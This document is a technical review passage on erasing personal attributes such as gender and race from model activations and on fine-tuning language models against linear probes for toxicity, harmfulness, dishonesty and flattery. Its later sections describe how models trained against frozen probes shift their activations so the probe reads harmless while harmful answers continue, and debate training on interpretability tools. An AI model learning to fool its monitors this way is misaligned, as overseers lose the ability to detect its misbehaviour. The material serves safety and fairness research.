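Permissions should also be separate from the model's internal picture of the user. If verified account status decides whether roleplay is allowed, a user can set the dashboard to "adult" for a more grown-up tone without unlocking anything. Enforcing this requires a separate check on the replies, because changing the picture can also change what the model discloses.

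Software can keep the two apart and still act on a contradiction between them. When a user says they are 13 on an account registered to a 19-year-old, the software could ask for proof of age. This would have caught the institute's testers. Teenagers would soon learn not to mention their age, which would make the signal much less useful, but it might still work for the youngest users, who are the least likely to know that mentioning their age matters.

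## Removing a personal attribute from the representation

Restricting who can change an attribute leaves it inside the network, where it can still shape answers. A developer who wants women and men to get the same travel advice might therefore try to remove gender from the activations. The network computes its answer from its activations, so if they carry no information about gender, the answer can't depend on it.

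The reasoning is sound, but it is very hard to show that no information is left. A probe that scores at chance shows only that this particular probe failed to find any. Researchers learned this mostly between 2018 and 2022, from text classifiers and language models far smaller than today's chatbots. Most tests on larger models date from 2026.

### Training with an adversary

The best-known method adds an opponent to the training. An *encoder* turns a text x into activations h(x), and a task classifier c uses them to predict a label y, such as whether a tweet is happy or sad. A second classifier, the *adversary*, tries to predict the personal attribute z from the same activations. Training has two objectives:

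- The adversary minimises L(adv(h(x)), z).
- The encoder and the task classifier minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z).

L is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. It is usually −ln of the probability assigned to the right answer, so an adversary that assigns 90% probability to the right gender has a loss of 0.11, and one that assigns 50% has a loss of 0.69. With a task loss of 0.40, subtracting the adversary's loss gives the encoder a total of 0.29 in the first case and −0.29 in the second. Training lowers this total, so it favours an encoder whose output lets the adversary predict gender no better than chance.

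A *gradient-reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary makes it possible to train for both objectives in one run. In training, activations pass forward to produce a prediction, then a gradient passes back, showing how each number should change to reduce the loss. The layer passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary therefore learns normally, while the encoder learns to make the adversary's predictions worse. A larger λ puts more weight on worsening those predictions relative to the task.

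Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on tweets. Their encoder was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They trained it to predict either a tweet's sentiment, which they inferred from its emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user, after deleting the emojis and mentions from the text. The attributes were race, gender and age, each with two equally common values, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The race labels were estimated from location and dialect, so they may reflect how people write more than their race.

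During training on sentiment, the adversary's accuracy on race dropped to around chance and stayed there, at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. That would have convinced most developers that race had been removed. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, and it predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%.

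The 56% accuracy is for a single tweet. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets by one person would be right about 89% of the time. One person's tweets resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but a long conversation could still reveal much more than one message.

The other attributes leaked too. The table shows the accuracy of a new classifier after each kind of training, including attempts to strengthen the adversary.

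| Attribute and task | No adversary | One adversary | Best larger adversary | Best heavier adversary | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| Race, mentions | 71.5% | 63.1% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gender, mentions | 60.1% | 58.5% | 55.4% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Age, mentions | 59.4% | 57.3% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 55.7% |

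The larger adversaries had 500 to 8,000 hidden units, compared with 300 in the standard one, and the heavier ones had a λ of up to 5, compared with 1. Both columns show the best of several attempts, so they make the method look better than a typical attempt would. No setting worked best in every case. An adversary with 5,000 units left age slightly easier to read from the representation (60.2%) than no adversary did. With λ at 5, the network never learned to predict sentiment, and with ten adversaries the researchers could not train it on the main task.

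The results were worse when Elazar and Goldberg correlated race with sentiment in the training data, as attributes and tasks often are in real data. After training with one adversary, a classifier could still predict race from the representation with 60.6% accuracy, and every larger or more heavily weighted adversary that they tried left race easier to predict. Using five adversaries together reduced the accuracy to 58.6%.

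New classifiers beat chance even on the training tweets, which rules out the explanation that the encoder had cleaned those tweets perfectly and failed only on others. A likelier reason is that the adversary has to keep adjusting to a changing encoder, and the encoder has to fool only the current adversary. A new classifier is trained on an encoder that has stopped changing. Rare words also seem to contribute, since the encoder had few chances to learn to disguise them. The tweets that new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others.

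### A stronger version

In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tried to fix these problems. They replaced the LSTM with BERT, an early language model, and inserted a small network called a scrubber between BERT and the two classifiers. They trained the scrubber mainly to make the adversary spread its probabilities evenly over the attribute's possible values.

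On the same kinds of tweets, this reduced a new classifier's accuracy from 18.5 points above chance to 0.8 for gender and from 10.1 to 4.7 for age, with almost no loss of accuracy at detecting mentions. For race, the classifier's accuracy fell from 31.2 points above chance to 8.2, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. The method nearly succeeded for gender, but race was still easier to predict than in the older LSTM with five adversaries, partly because BERT had encoded far more about it to begin with.

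Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tried penalising the adversary's probability for the correct value. For an attribute with two values, the scrubber learned to make the adversary choose the wrong one. All the information was still there, because if a classifier always answers "man" for women and "woman" for men, anyone who knows this can reverse its answers. A score well below chance is therefore as much a sign of leakage as one well above it. They dropped this penalty for two-valued attributes.

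The method comes with a proof that the representation does not leak the attribute once training ends, but the proof assumes that the adversary is the best possible classifier. Elazar and Goldberg had shown that a real adversary can fall well short of that.

### Removing directions

A different approach edits the network's activations instead of its weights. The earliest versions worked on word embeddings and removed the direction that runs from "she" to "he". Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", and by the researchers' own measure most of the bias was gone.

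Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two sets of word embeddings from which other researchers had tried to remove gender. One team had edited finished embeddings, and the other had trained new ones that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could then discard. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had originally leaned most strongly male or female and used a program to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leaning 92.5% of the time for the edited embeddings and 85.6% for the retrained ones. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words and tested on 4,000 others was 88.9% and 96.5% accurate, respectively.

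This happened because the words stayed close to each other. "Nurse" had moved away from "she" but was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so a classifier could identify the group without the direction that originally defined it.

If one direction is not enough, the obvious response is to remove more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

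1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and scale its direction w to length one.
2. Replace every h with h − (w·h)w, which leaves nothing along w.
3. Train another linear classifier on the result and repeat, until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common group.

After 35 rounds of removing gender information from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, scored at chance, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still got 85.0%. Testing only the first two classifiers would have missed the gender information that remained.

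Removing many directions also removes useful information. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Accuracy at naming the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a much smaller edit. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activations. One half of the proof is easy to see. The average of w·h + b over a group is w·(the group's average h) + b, so if women and men have the same average activations, every linear probe gives them the same average score. The LEACE formula makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

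r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Erasing an attribute with two values removes only one direction. In the BERT biographies, linear classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, and accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

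The guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the edit, because equal averages hold only there (He, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing*). A fully trained linear probe must score at chance on that data, so testing it there provides no evidence about whether the edit works for other people.

### What a linear guarantee misses

Suppose two numbers in the activations, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The user is a woman if they have the same sign and a man if they don't, so the sign of x₁·x₂ gives the user's gender.

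| x₁ | x₂ | x₁·x₂ | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Woman |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Woman |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Man |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Man |

The average is (0, 0) for women and (0, 0) for men. LEACE therefore has nothing to remove and returns the activations unchanged. A fully trained linear probe gives everyone 50%. Other linear probes do no better on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen woman above a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. For every woman whom a linear probe scores high there is another whom it scores equally low, and likewise for men, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. (Plain accuracy is less clear-cut. A cut-off chosen by hand, such as x₁ + x₂ > 1, gets three of the four rows right.)

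A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two numbers always identifies gender correctly. A probe that computes the absolute value of x₁ + x₂ also works, because the result is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man. A network needs only two hidden units to compute this. The later layers of a language model have thousands of hidden units and could detect gender in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore designed their method for activations that go straight into a linear classifier, and they state that it does not protect against nonlinear classifiers.

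An attribute can also seem to be gone from a dataset as a whole but still be readable within parts of it. He et al. found this in activations from medical image models. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the private attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is common with that diagnosis. After LEACE, a classifier trying to detect the tube across all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. For a chatbot, this would be like hiding gender across all users while leaving it readable among nurses.

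They also proved that this is partly unavoidable. When the task and the attribute are correlated, an edit that removes linear traces of the attribute across the whole population can't also remove them within each task group without destroying the linear signal for the task.

### Removal that damages the task

All the methods that rely on a probe assume that it has found only the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can also use features that are only correlated with the attribute, even when the attribute's own features would give perfect accuracy.

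Take an invented case with two activations. The first is positive for nurses and negative for doctors, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. A profession classifier uses only the first, so it ignores gender completely. Because most of the nurses in the data are women, the gender probe learns a slanted direction, w = (0.6, 0.8). Now remove w from two nurses:

- A woman at (1, 2) has w·h = 2.2, so her first number becomes 1 − 2.2 × 0.6 = −0.32.
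- A man at (1, −2) has w·h = −1, so his becomes 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.6.

Before the removal, the classifier treated the woman and the man alike. The removal caused it to classify the woman as a doctor and the man as a nurse.

Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing in experiments with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They began with classifiers trained to ignore the unwanted attribute, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. After enough rounds on correlated data, iterative nullspace projection cut accuracy to chance on a language-inference task and below 60% on two sets of tweets. Stopping early was not safe either, because in a synthetic test the classifier already relied on the attribute more than it had at the start by the time accuracy began to drop. Adversarial training also made some classifiers that had ignored the attribute start using it.

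The researchers measured a classifier's reliance on the attribute by testing it on people who break the usual pattern, such as male nurses. If the classifier classifies 60% of these people correctly and one that ignores gender classifies 80% correctly, its *spuriousness score* is |1 − 60/80| = 0.25. On the tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce this score compared with ordinary training.

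They also criticise Elazar and Goldberg for counting any readable trace of the attribute as a failure, since a network may hold information it never uses. This criticism is fair if the aim is equal treatment, but if the developer has promised that the attribute is gone, a readable trace breaks that promise whether or not the network uses it. A separate test is needed to find out whether unequal answers persist after removal.

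### Larger language models

Removal is harder in a running language model because each layer works on the output of the one before. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer, fitting each edit after the earlier ones were in place. They removed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from models with up to 30 billion parameters. The largest model's error in predicting text rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Gender is presumably less essential to writing a sentence than grammar, so removing it should raise the error less, but they did not test removing a personal attribute from these models.

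Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar ran the broadest test so far in *MANCE* (2026). They took activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and tried to remove gender, sycophancy and safety labels. After each removal, they trained a new nonlinear probe to predict the label. After LEACE, the probe beat always guessing the most common value by about 18 to 19 points, averaged over the three labels. After iterative nullspace projection, the margin was about 14 to 16 points. Linear erasure therefore leaves information behind in recent models too.

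The paper's own method repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and shifts each activation to lower the probe's reading. To avoid damaging other information, it shifts activations only in directions in which similar, unedited activations naturally vary. The best version brought a new probe down to chance on gender in 12 of the 13 models when accuracy on profession was allowed to fall by up to five points. When the limit was one point, it did so in only three.

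That is real progress, but the test probe was a small neural network of the same general kind as the probes that guided the removal. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores come from one fixed way of probing and don't guarantee that the attribute can't be recovered. They also reported results from whichever removal step left the least leakage, which makes every method that works in steps look more effective.

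The main alternative in those tests, the method from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), did not reduce gender prediction to chance in any of the 13 models within the five-point limit. It can also change the length of the activation list, so a developer can't always put the result back into the model. Another nonlinear method, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), makes an attribute steadily harder to recover as it keeps fewer dimensions, but the added privacy again means losing other information.

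*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) offers a guarantee that also covers nonlinear probes. Its method trains one network to produce activations without the attribute and a second to rebuild the originals from those activations plus the attribute's value. If the rebuilding is perfect and the cleaned activations are statistically independent of the attribute, then only the attribute has been removed. But training is not guaranteed to meet both conditions. The proof also assumes that everything else worth keeping is unrelated to the attribute, which is false when the attribute is gender and the information to keep includes profession.

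The results are good but uneven. After erasure, a classifier's accuracy on gender in biographies was about 57% for DeepSeek-7B, close to chance, while its accuracy on profession stayed at 76%. For the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, the reported setting kept accuracy on profession at 81% but left accuracy on gender at about 63%. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee" and that removing too little can create a false sense of protection.

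Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no practical edit could block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could hold an attribute in something like encrypted form. The newer methods don't refute the conjecture, since each has been shown to work only against the classifiers its developers tried.

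The gender tests on large models also used biographies, where the gender is that of the person described. None of these studies removed a chatbot's picture of its user and then continued the conversation. Penalising a probe's score during training goes further than removal, and the network can adapt to the penalty.

### The check to run

After any removal, the developer should freeze the model and train new classifiers from scratch to predict the attribute. These should include a linear probe, small and large neural networks, and a kernel method such as the support vector machine that missed what a small network found. The adversary or probe that guided the removal isn't a valid test, because the removal was designed to defeat it. The developer should report the strongest classifier's result, since an average would hide a single classifier that can still predict the attribute.

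When a developer tests several classifiers and picks the strongest, it may beat chance only by luck. If ten useless classifiers each guess the gender of 400 people, the best will typically score about 54%. The developer should use one group of people to train the classifiers, a second to pick the strongest and a third to score it, and should not have used data from any of these people in the removal. A score far below chance also shows that the representation still contains information about the attribute.

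When the attribute is correlated with the task, 50% accuracy is the wrong baseline for the test. If 80% of nurses and 20% of doctors are women, a probe that can tell the professions apart can guess gender with 80% accuracy, even if the activations reveal nothing else about it. The developer should repeat the test among nurses only and among doctors only, where profession no longer helps. In a language model, the developer should also test the layers after the edit, because their nonlinear steps can expose traces that a linear probe would otherwise miss, such as the sign of x₁·x₂.

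## Training a model against a probe

A developer can fine-tune a model to lower a probe's reading, rather than edit the activations of a finished model as erasure does. Adversarial training of tweet classifiers was an early version of this. Since 2024, researchers have tried it on larger language models, mostly to reduce toxic, flattering or dishonest answers. There seems to be no published study that trains a text chatbot against a probe for its user's age, gender or income, so most of the evidence comes from studies with other targets.

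### Three ways to use the probe

The most direct method adds the probe's reading to the loss as a penalty:

L_total = L_task + λ·p(h)

L_task is the ordinary training loss, such as the error in predicting the next word. The probe's reading of the activations is p(h), and λ sets how much it counts. The gradient of the penalty passes back through the probe to the activations. For a linear probe it is

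λ·p(1 − p)·w

The factor p(1 − p) sets only the size of the gradient, which is largest when p = 0.5. The gradient always runs along w, whatever the conversation is about. The penalty therefore trains the network to move its activations away from w, regardless of how the answer is worded.

The gradient flows from the activations back to the layers before the probe, since only those layers affect what the probe reads. If the probe is at layer 20, the layers from 21 onwards get no gradient from the penalty. The task loss still trains those later layers, and it favours any change that helps them recover useful information from wherever it is now represented.

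Suppose a toxicity probe gives toxic replies a z of 2 (88%) and harmless ones a z of −2 (12%). Fine-tuning then shifts all the activations by the same amount, so every z falls by 6. The probe now gives toxic replies 1.8% and harmless ones 0.03%, and the penalty has almost disappeared. But the z for toxic replies is still 4 higher than for harmless ones. Because the shift is the same every time, later layers can cancel it by adding a constant, and the model can keep writing the same replies.

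A second method uses the probe to label examples. In *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one to prefer (y⁺) and one to avoid (y⁻). The loss for a pair is

L = −ln σ(β·[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here σ is the sigmoid, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if the model becomes twice as likely to write the better answer and half as likely to write the worse one. The probe is used to label which answer is better, but it doesn't appear in the formula. The gradient runs through the probabilities of the words, so the model can't lower the loss by rearranging its activations and writing the same text. It can still learn the wrong thing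 if the probe's labels are wrong.

The third method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, gets a score for it (the *reward*), and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The probe's reading can be part of the reward. Usually the gradient again runs only through the probabilities of the words, with the reward as a multiplier. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the reward for the same text can change as those activations change. Having the probe read a frozen copy of the model prevents this, so the reward can change only if the text does.

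### A test on toxic replies

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried penalties and preference pairs on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, and a text classifier classified 23% of its replies as toxic. They trained each probe on 500 replies, using the average activations at layer 20.

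For preference training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and the researchers trained it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe reading over the one with the highest. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to choose the pairs. For penalty training, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments, with and without a penalty. This simulates a situation where a developer wants a model to learn from unfiltered web text without picking up its tone.

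They then tested three sets of probes: the ones used in training, held-out ones not used in training, and refitted ones trained from scratch on the changed model. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs from text classifier | 11% | None | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
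| Preference pairs from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without penalty | 38% | 0.974 (unused) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning with ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training reduced toxicity, but the penalty barely did. The percentages come from 100 prompts and a single training run. The difference between 38% and 35% is therefore only three replies, and 11%, 14% and 15% are too close to rank. Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy.

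A stronger penalty didn't clearly help either. A separate comparison used ten probes, combined in three different ways, with the penalty weight λ raised from 1 to 1,000. Toxicity ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty, and did not fall steadily as λ rose. One likely reason is that the text in this kind of training is fixed. The model could not lower the penalty by writing something kinder, because the toxic words came from the dataset and the task loss trained the model to predict them. To lower both the penalty and the task loss, it had to process toxic text with activations that a probe would score as harmless.

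An equal drop in every probe reading would hardly change the AUROC scores, because the replies would keep the same ranking, even if none still read as toxic enough to trigger an alarm. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened during training with the penalty, and that choosing a new threshold would restore much of the probes' accuracy.

More surprisingly, they found that toxicity stayed easier to read after training on the probes' choices (0.926 and 0.992) than after training on the text classifier's (0.770). They suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that separate good replies from bad ones. That explanation is doubtful because in both cases the model was trained only on pairs of texts, not on its activations.

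The refitted probes' score of 0.770 is also odd, because the held-out probes, which came from the original model, scored 0.866 on the same changed model. The information needed to score at least 0.866 was therefore still there, and the refitted probes probably had too little data to learn from. If each was again fitted on 500 replies, and 11% were toxic, it had only about 55 toxic examples. The text classifier also supplied the labels for testing the probes. After training against that classifier, the replies it still labeled toxic may have been borderline cases that any probe would find hard. The experiment shows that preference training with a probe can work without making the probe useless, but it is weak evidence that such training preserves readability better than the alternative.

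### Frozen probes and updated probes

A developer can also refit the probe during training, so that the penalty still applies when the model changes how it represents the information. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared refitting the probe with keeping it frozen. At each step, the model wrote answers, the probe gave every token a score z, and the gradient passed back through the probe. The loss for each token was max(0, 1 + z), which is zero when z is −1 or lower. A second term discouraged the model from changing its answers to ordinary requests.

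The first experiments were meant to stop two models from helping with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals, and the other was Mistral 7B, which never had that safeguard. With frozen probes, training reduced the probe loss to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted uniformly, as in the toxicity example, until both lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. New probes could still tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as before training.

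When the researchers updated the probes after every step, the model's harmfulness fell substantially and its scores on general tests stayed close to their original values. The probe's direction turned by up to 90 degrees during training, so the final direction could be unrelated to the initial one. Training a new probe from scratch at each step worked about as well as adjusting the old one, so the benefit came from keeping the probe up to date as the model changed.

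However, the models did not learn to refuse harmful requests, and at most 1% of their answers to them were explicit refusals at the training steps the researchers selected. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked helpful but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The loss defines a region that the activations should stay out of, but it doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. When the researchers fitted a new probe to the model that gave the recipe, the probe's highest readings were on the word "bomb", although the reply as a whole read as harmless.

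The honesty experiments went better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. The answers stayed coherent. For example, when told to write an article proving that *T. rex* never existed, the trained model objected that the dinosaur did exist. The honesty gains are probably somewhat overstated, because for each run the researchers reported the training step with the highest honesty on the same 100 questions, among the steps that kept 95% of general ability.

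New probes still detected dishonesty after training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 against 0.99 before, on text similar to the probes' training data. On the MASK questions, which the researchers used to measure the gain in honesty, a new probe scored 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 on the original model. Training had therefore removed little of what a linear probe could detect, though probes were already much less accurate on MASK before training. The main test also used text from a fixed dataset, so it shows that the model still distinguishes honest text from dishonest text, which is slightly different from showing that a probe would catch the model in a lie of its own.

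### Probes that read another model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, kept the probe out of the chatbot altogether. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second language model that scores answers as a human rater would. The researchers trained a linear probe on the reward model's activations to detect flattery, and subtracted its reading from the score:

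R̂ = R − λ·S

R is the original score and S is the probe's z, without the sigmoid. They chose λ so that the flattery term varied about three-quarters as much as the original score.

A probe trained only on matters of opinion would classify any agreement with the user as flattery, including agreement that the earth is round. The training data therefore also included questions with a right answer, and a reply was labelled as flattery only if the user was wrong and the model agreed. The finished probe was 94% accurate on test examples.

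To measure flattery, researchers asked a chatbot, OpenChat-3.5, to comment on 300 poems, and told it that the user liked or disliked each one. A chatbot that doesn't flatter should be about equally positive either way. The chatbot wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and the reward model picked the best. Picking from more comments increased the effect of the user's opinion when the reward model used its original score, but reduced that effect when the score included the flattery term.

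This experiment changed no weights, so the chatbot could not have learned to evade the probe. Picking the best of 32 answers is also much weaker optimization than thousands of training steps. The result still shows that a probe can be good enough to choose between answers, which is necessary for using it to build preference pairs or assign rewards.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, trained the weights of Gemma-3-12B so that it would make fewer false claims. One pair of probes marked claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim, and a second pair of probes supplied the reward for its retractions and corrections. During training, these reward probes read the activations of the frozen original model as it processed text from the model being trained.

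The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model's first answers. Another 35 came from inserting its corrections while it was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the reduction therefore depended on running the probes alongside the model, and the change to the weights alone had a modest effect.

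The model showed little sign of having learned to mislead the probes. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not just become vague. The reward probes also worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but accept that this could change with more training. The same AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the data for the probes and judged the final results, so the 58% figure would not reveal any errors that it consistently misses.

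The frozen copy makes training more expensive because the developer has to run a second model throughout. But the researchers estimate that 300 steps of probe rewards cost $3,818, whereas using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost about $344,000.

### What a falling score means

A frozen probe can get worse even when the model isn't trained against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a frozen probe, fitted to the original model, fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. About half of the frozen probe's decline therefore came from a mismatch between the old probe and the changed model, which refitting could fix.

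When a developer penalises a gender probe and its score drops, some of the drop is probably due to fine-tuning alone. To measure how much, the developer can train a second copy of the model on the same data for the same number of steps with λ set to 0, then fit new probes to both models. In the toxicity study, which had such a control, refitted probes scored 0.958 without the penalty and 0.973 or 0.957 with it, so the penalty had removed nothing that a new linear probe could detect.

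Held-out probes are of limited use because they also come from the original model and go out of date as its weights change. The ten training probes in the toxicity study had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each other, so a penalty along one probe's direction leaves most of another's unaffected. If a held-out probe still works, the information has survived. If it has stopped working, it could have failed for the same reason as the training probe or because it is out of date. Refitting a probe tests more directly whether the information has survived, but only within the limits of that kind of probe.

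The raw readings matter as well as AUROC. If every reading falls by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but a display or alarm with a fixed threshold can stop working. If the readings for men and women fall together, the drop doesn't show whether the model still distinguishes between them.

### The dispute over training on internals

In March 2025 the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026) quotes his argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz holds that developers should train only on a model's output, and not on the technique they use to inspect how the model produced it, because they rely on that technique to find out when the model is misbehaving. Training on the technique teaches the model to defeat it, and developers then can't see what they most need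 to see. The frozen-probe experiments show this on a small scale. The loss reached zero while the harmful answers continued, so anyone who watched only that probe would have thought the problem was solved.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda took a different position in February 2026. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* summarizes his view as being that both the benefits of such training and its risks to interpretability tools call for more experiments. One argument for this research is that all training, including training on outputs, optimizes some stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model trained on outputs can learn to produce answers that only look right. Some aims may also be easier to specify through the model's internals, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not because the model has recognized a test. And if training breaks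 linear probes, other interpretability tools, such as non-linear probes, may still work.

The disagreement over training against probes is narrower than it sounds, because researching a method is different from using it on a product. Much depends on whether the developer will still have a detector that training has not affected. Updating the probes during training made the penalty work, but it also puts more pressure on readability than using a frozen probe does. A frozen probe pushes the activations away from one direction, while a series of new probes pushes them away from every direction in which the information turns up. In the harmfulness experiments, most layers stayed readable, but some later ones became harder to read when the researchers trained a new probe from scratch at each step. Those runs lasted 50 steps, and the honesty runs lasted 30. They show that a short course of training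 can leave probes working, which is evidence against a blanket ban, but they don't show what would happen over thousands of steps.

Byrnes accepts that Mowshowitz's argument applies to straightforward training of language models, but looks for a design that avoids the problem. His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something in their beliefs. He argues that this works because the reward changes what people want without directly changing what they believe, so it doesn't distort the beliefs it depends on. Language models don't separate wants from beliefs in this way, but the frozen copy in the Goodfire experiment achieves something similar by simpler means, since training can change the activations that the reward probes read only by changing the text. Byrnes adds in a later correction that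 this kind of separation gives only partial protection, because the reward will still reinforce bad behaviour that arises by chance and that the detector misses.

Goodfire has described splitting the gradient into components with recognizable meanings and applying only some of them, instead of penalising what a detector finds. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post about the company's plans, discusses whether this design would be safer but does not reach a conclusion.

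### How far this applies to a user's attributes

The closest experiment to training away a model's internal picture of its user targeted the speaker's gender. In *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026) studied three chatbots that take speech directly as input and respond in stereotyped ways to male and female voices. They attached a gender classifier to the part of the network that processes sound, and trained that part to make the classifier fail while the classifier kept learning. They then removed the classifier and asked each chatbot for the speaker's gender.

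Accuracy at identifying speakers' gender fell from 99.9% to 54.5% for Qwen3-Omni and from 96.4% to 50.8% for Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Qwen3-Omni reached its score by calling 95.5% of the speakers female. Nemotron declined to answer for 37% of voices, which counted as wrong, and was right about 81% of the others. It also used the correct pronoun 72% of the time when asked to describe the voice, so its gender information had clearly survived despite the near-chance accuracy.

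Stereotyping fell in all three models but did not disappear. The researchers asked which of two words, such as "collaborative" or "independent", better described the speaker, and calculated a log odds ratio that is 0 when the voice makes no difference. The ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.10 for the older Qwen2-Audio, from 0.24 to 0.10 for Qwen3-Omni and from 0.25 to 0.18 for Nemotron. After training, Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron also used the wrong pronoun more often, and Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron gave shorter answers, probably because the training examples were short. Qwen3-Omni also leaned towards the stereotypically masculine word for all speakers, even though it said nearly all of them were female.

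Al Ali and colleagues then tried a gentler version, training a copy of each original model to recognize gender but answer as the gender-blind model would. Qwen3-Omni still recognized gender 99.9% of the time, but its stereotyping hardly changed (0.22 against 0.24), so it gained little of the gender-blind model's fairness.

A text chatbot differs from all these cases in ways that make the penalty look worse. A model can reduce toxicity by writing a different answer, but it can't change the user's gender or what the user typed. If the probe reads the activations at the end of the user's message, the model can lower the penalty only by changing how it represents the same words. The toxicity model had the same constraint when it had to predict fixed comments, and the penalty did little there.

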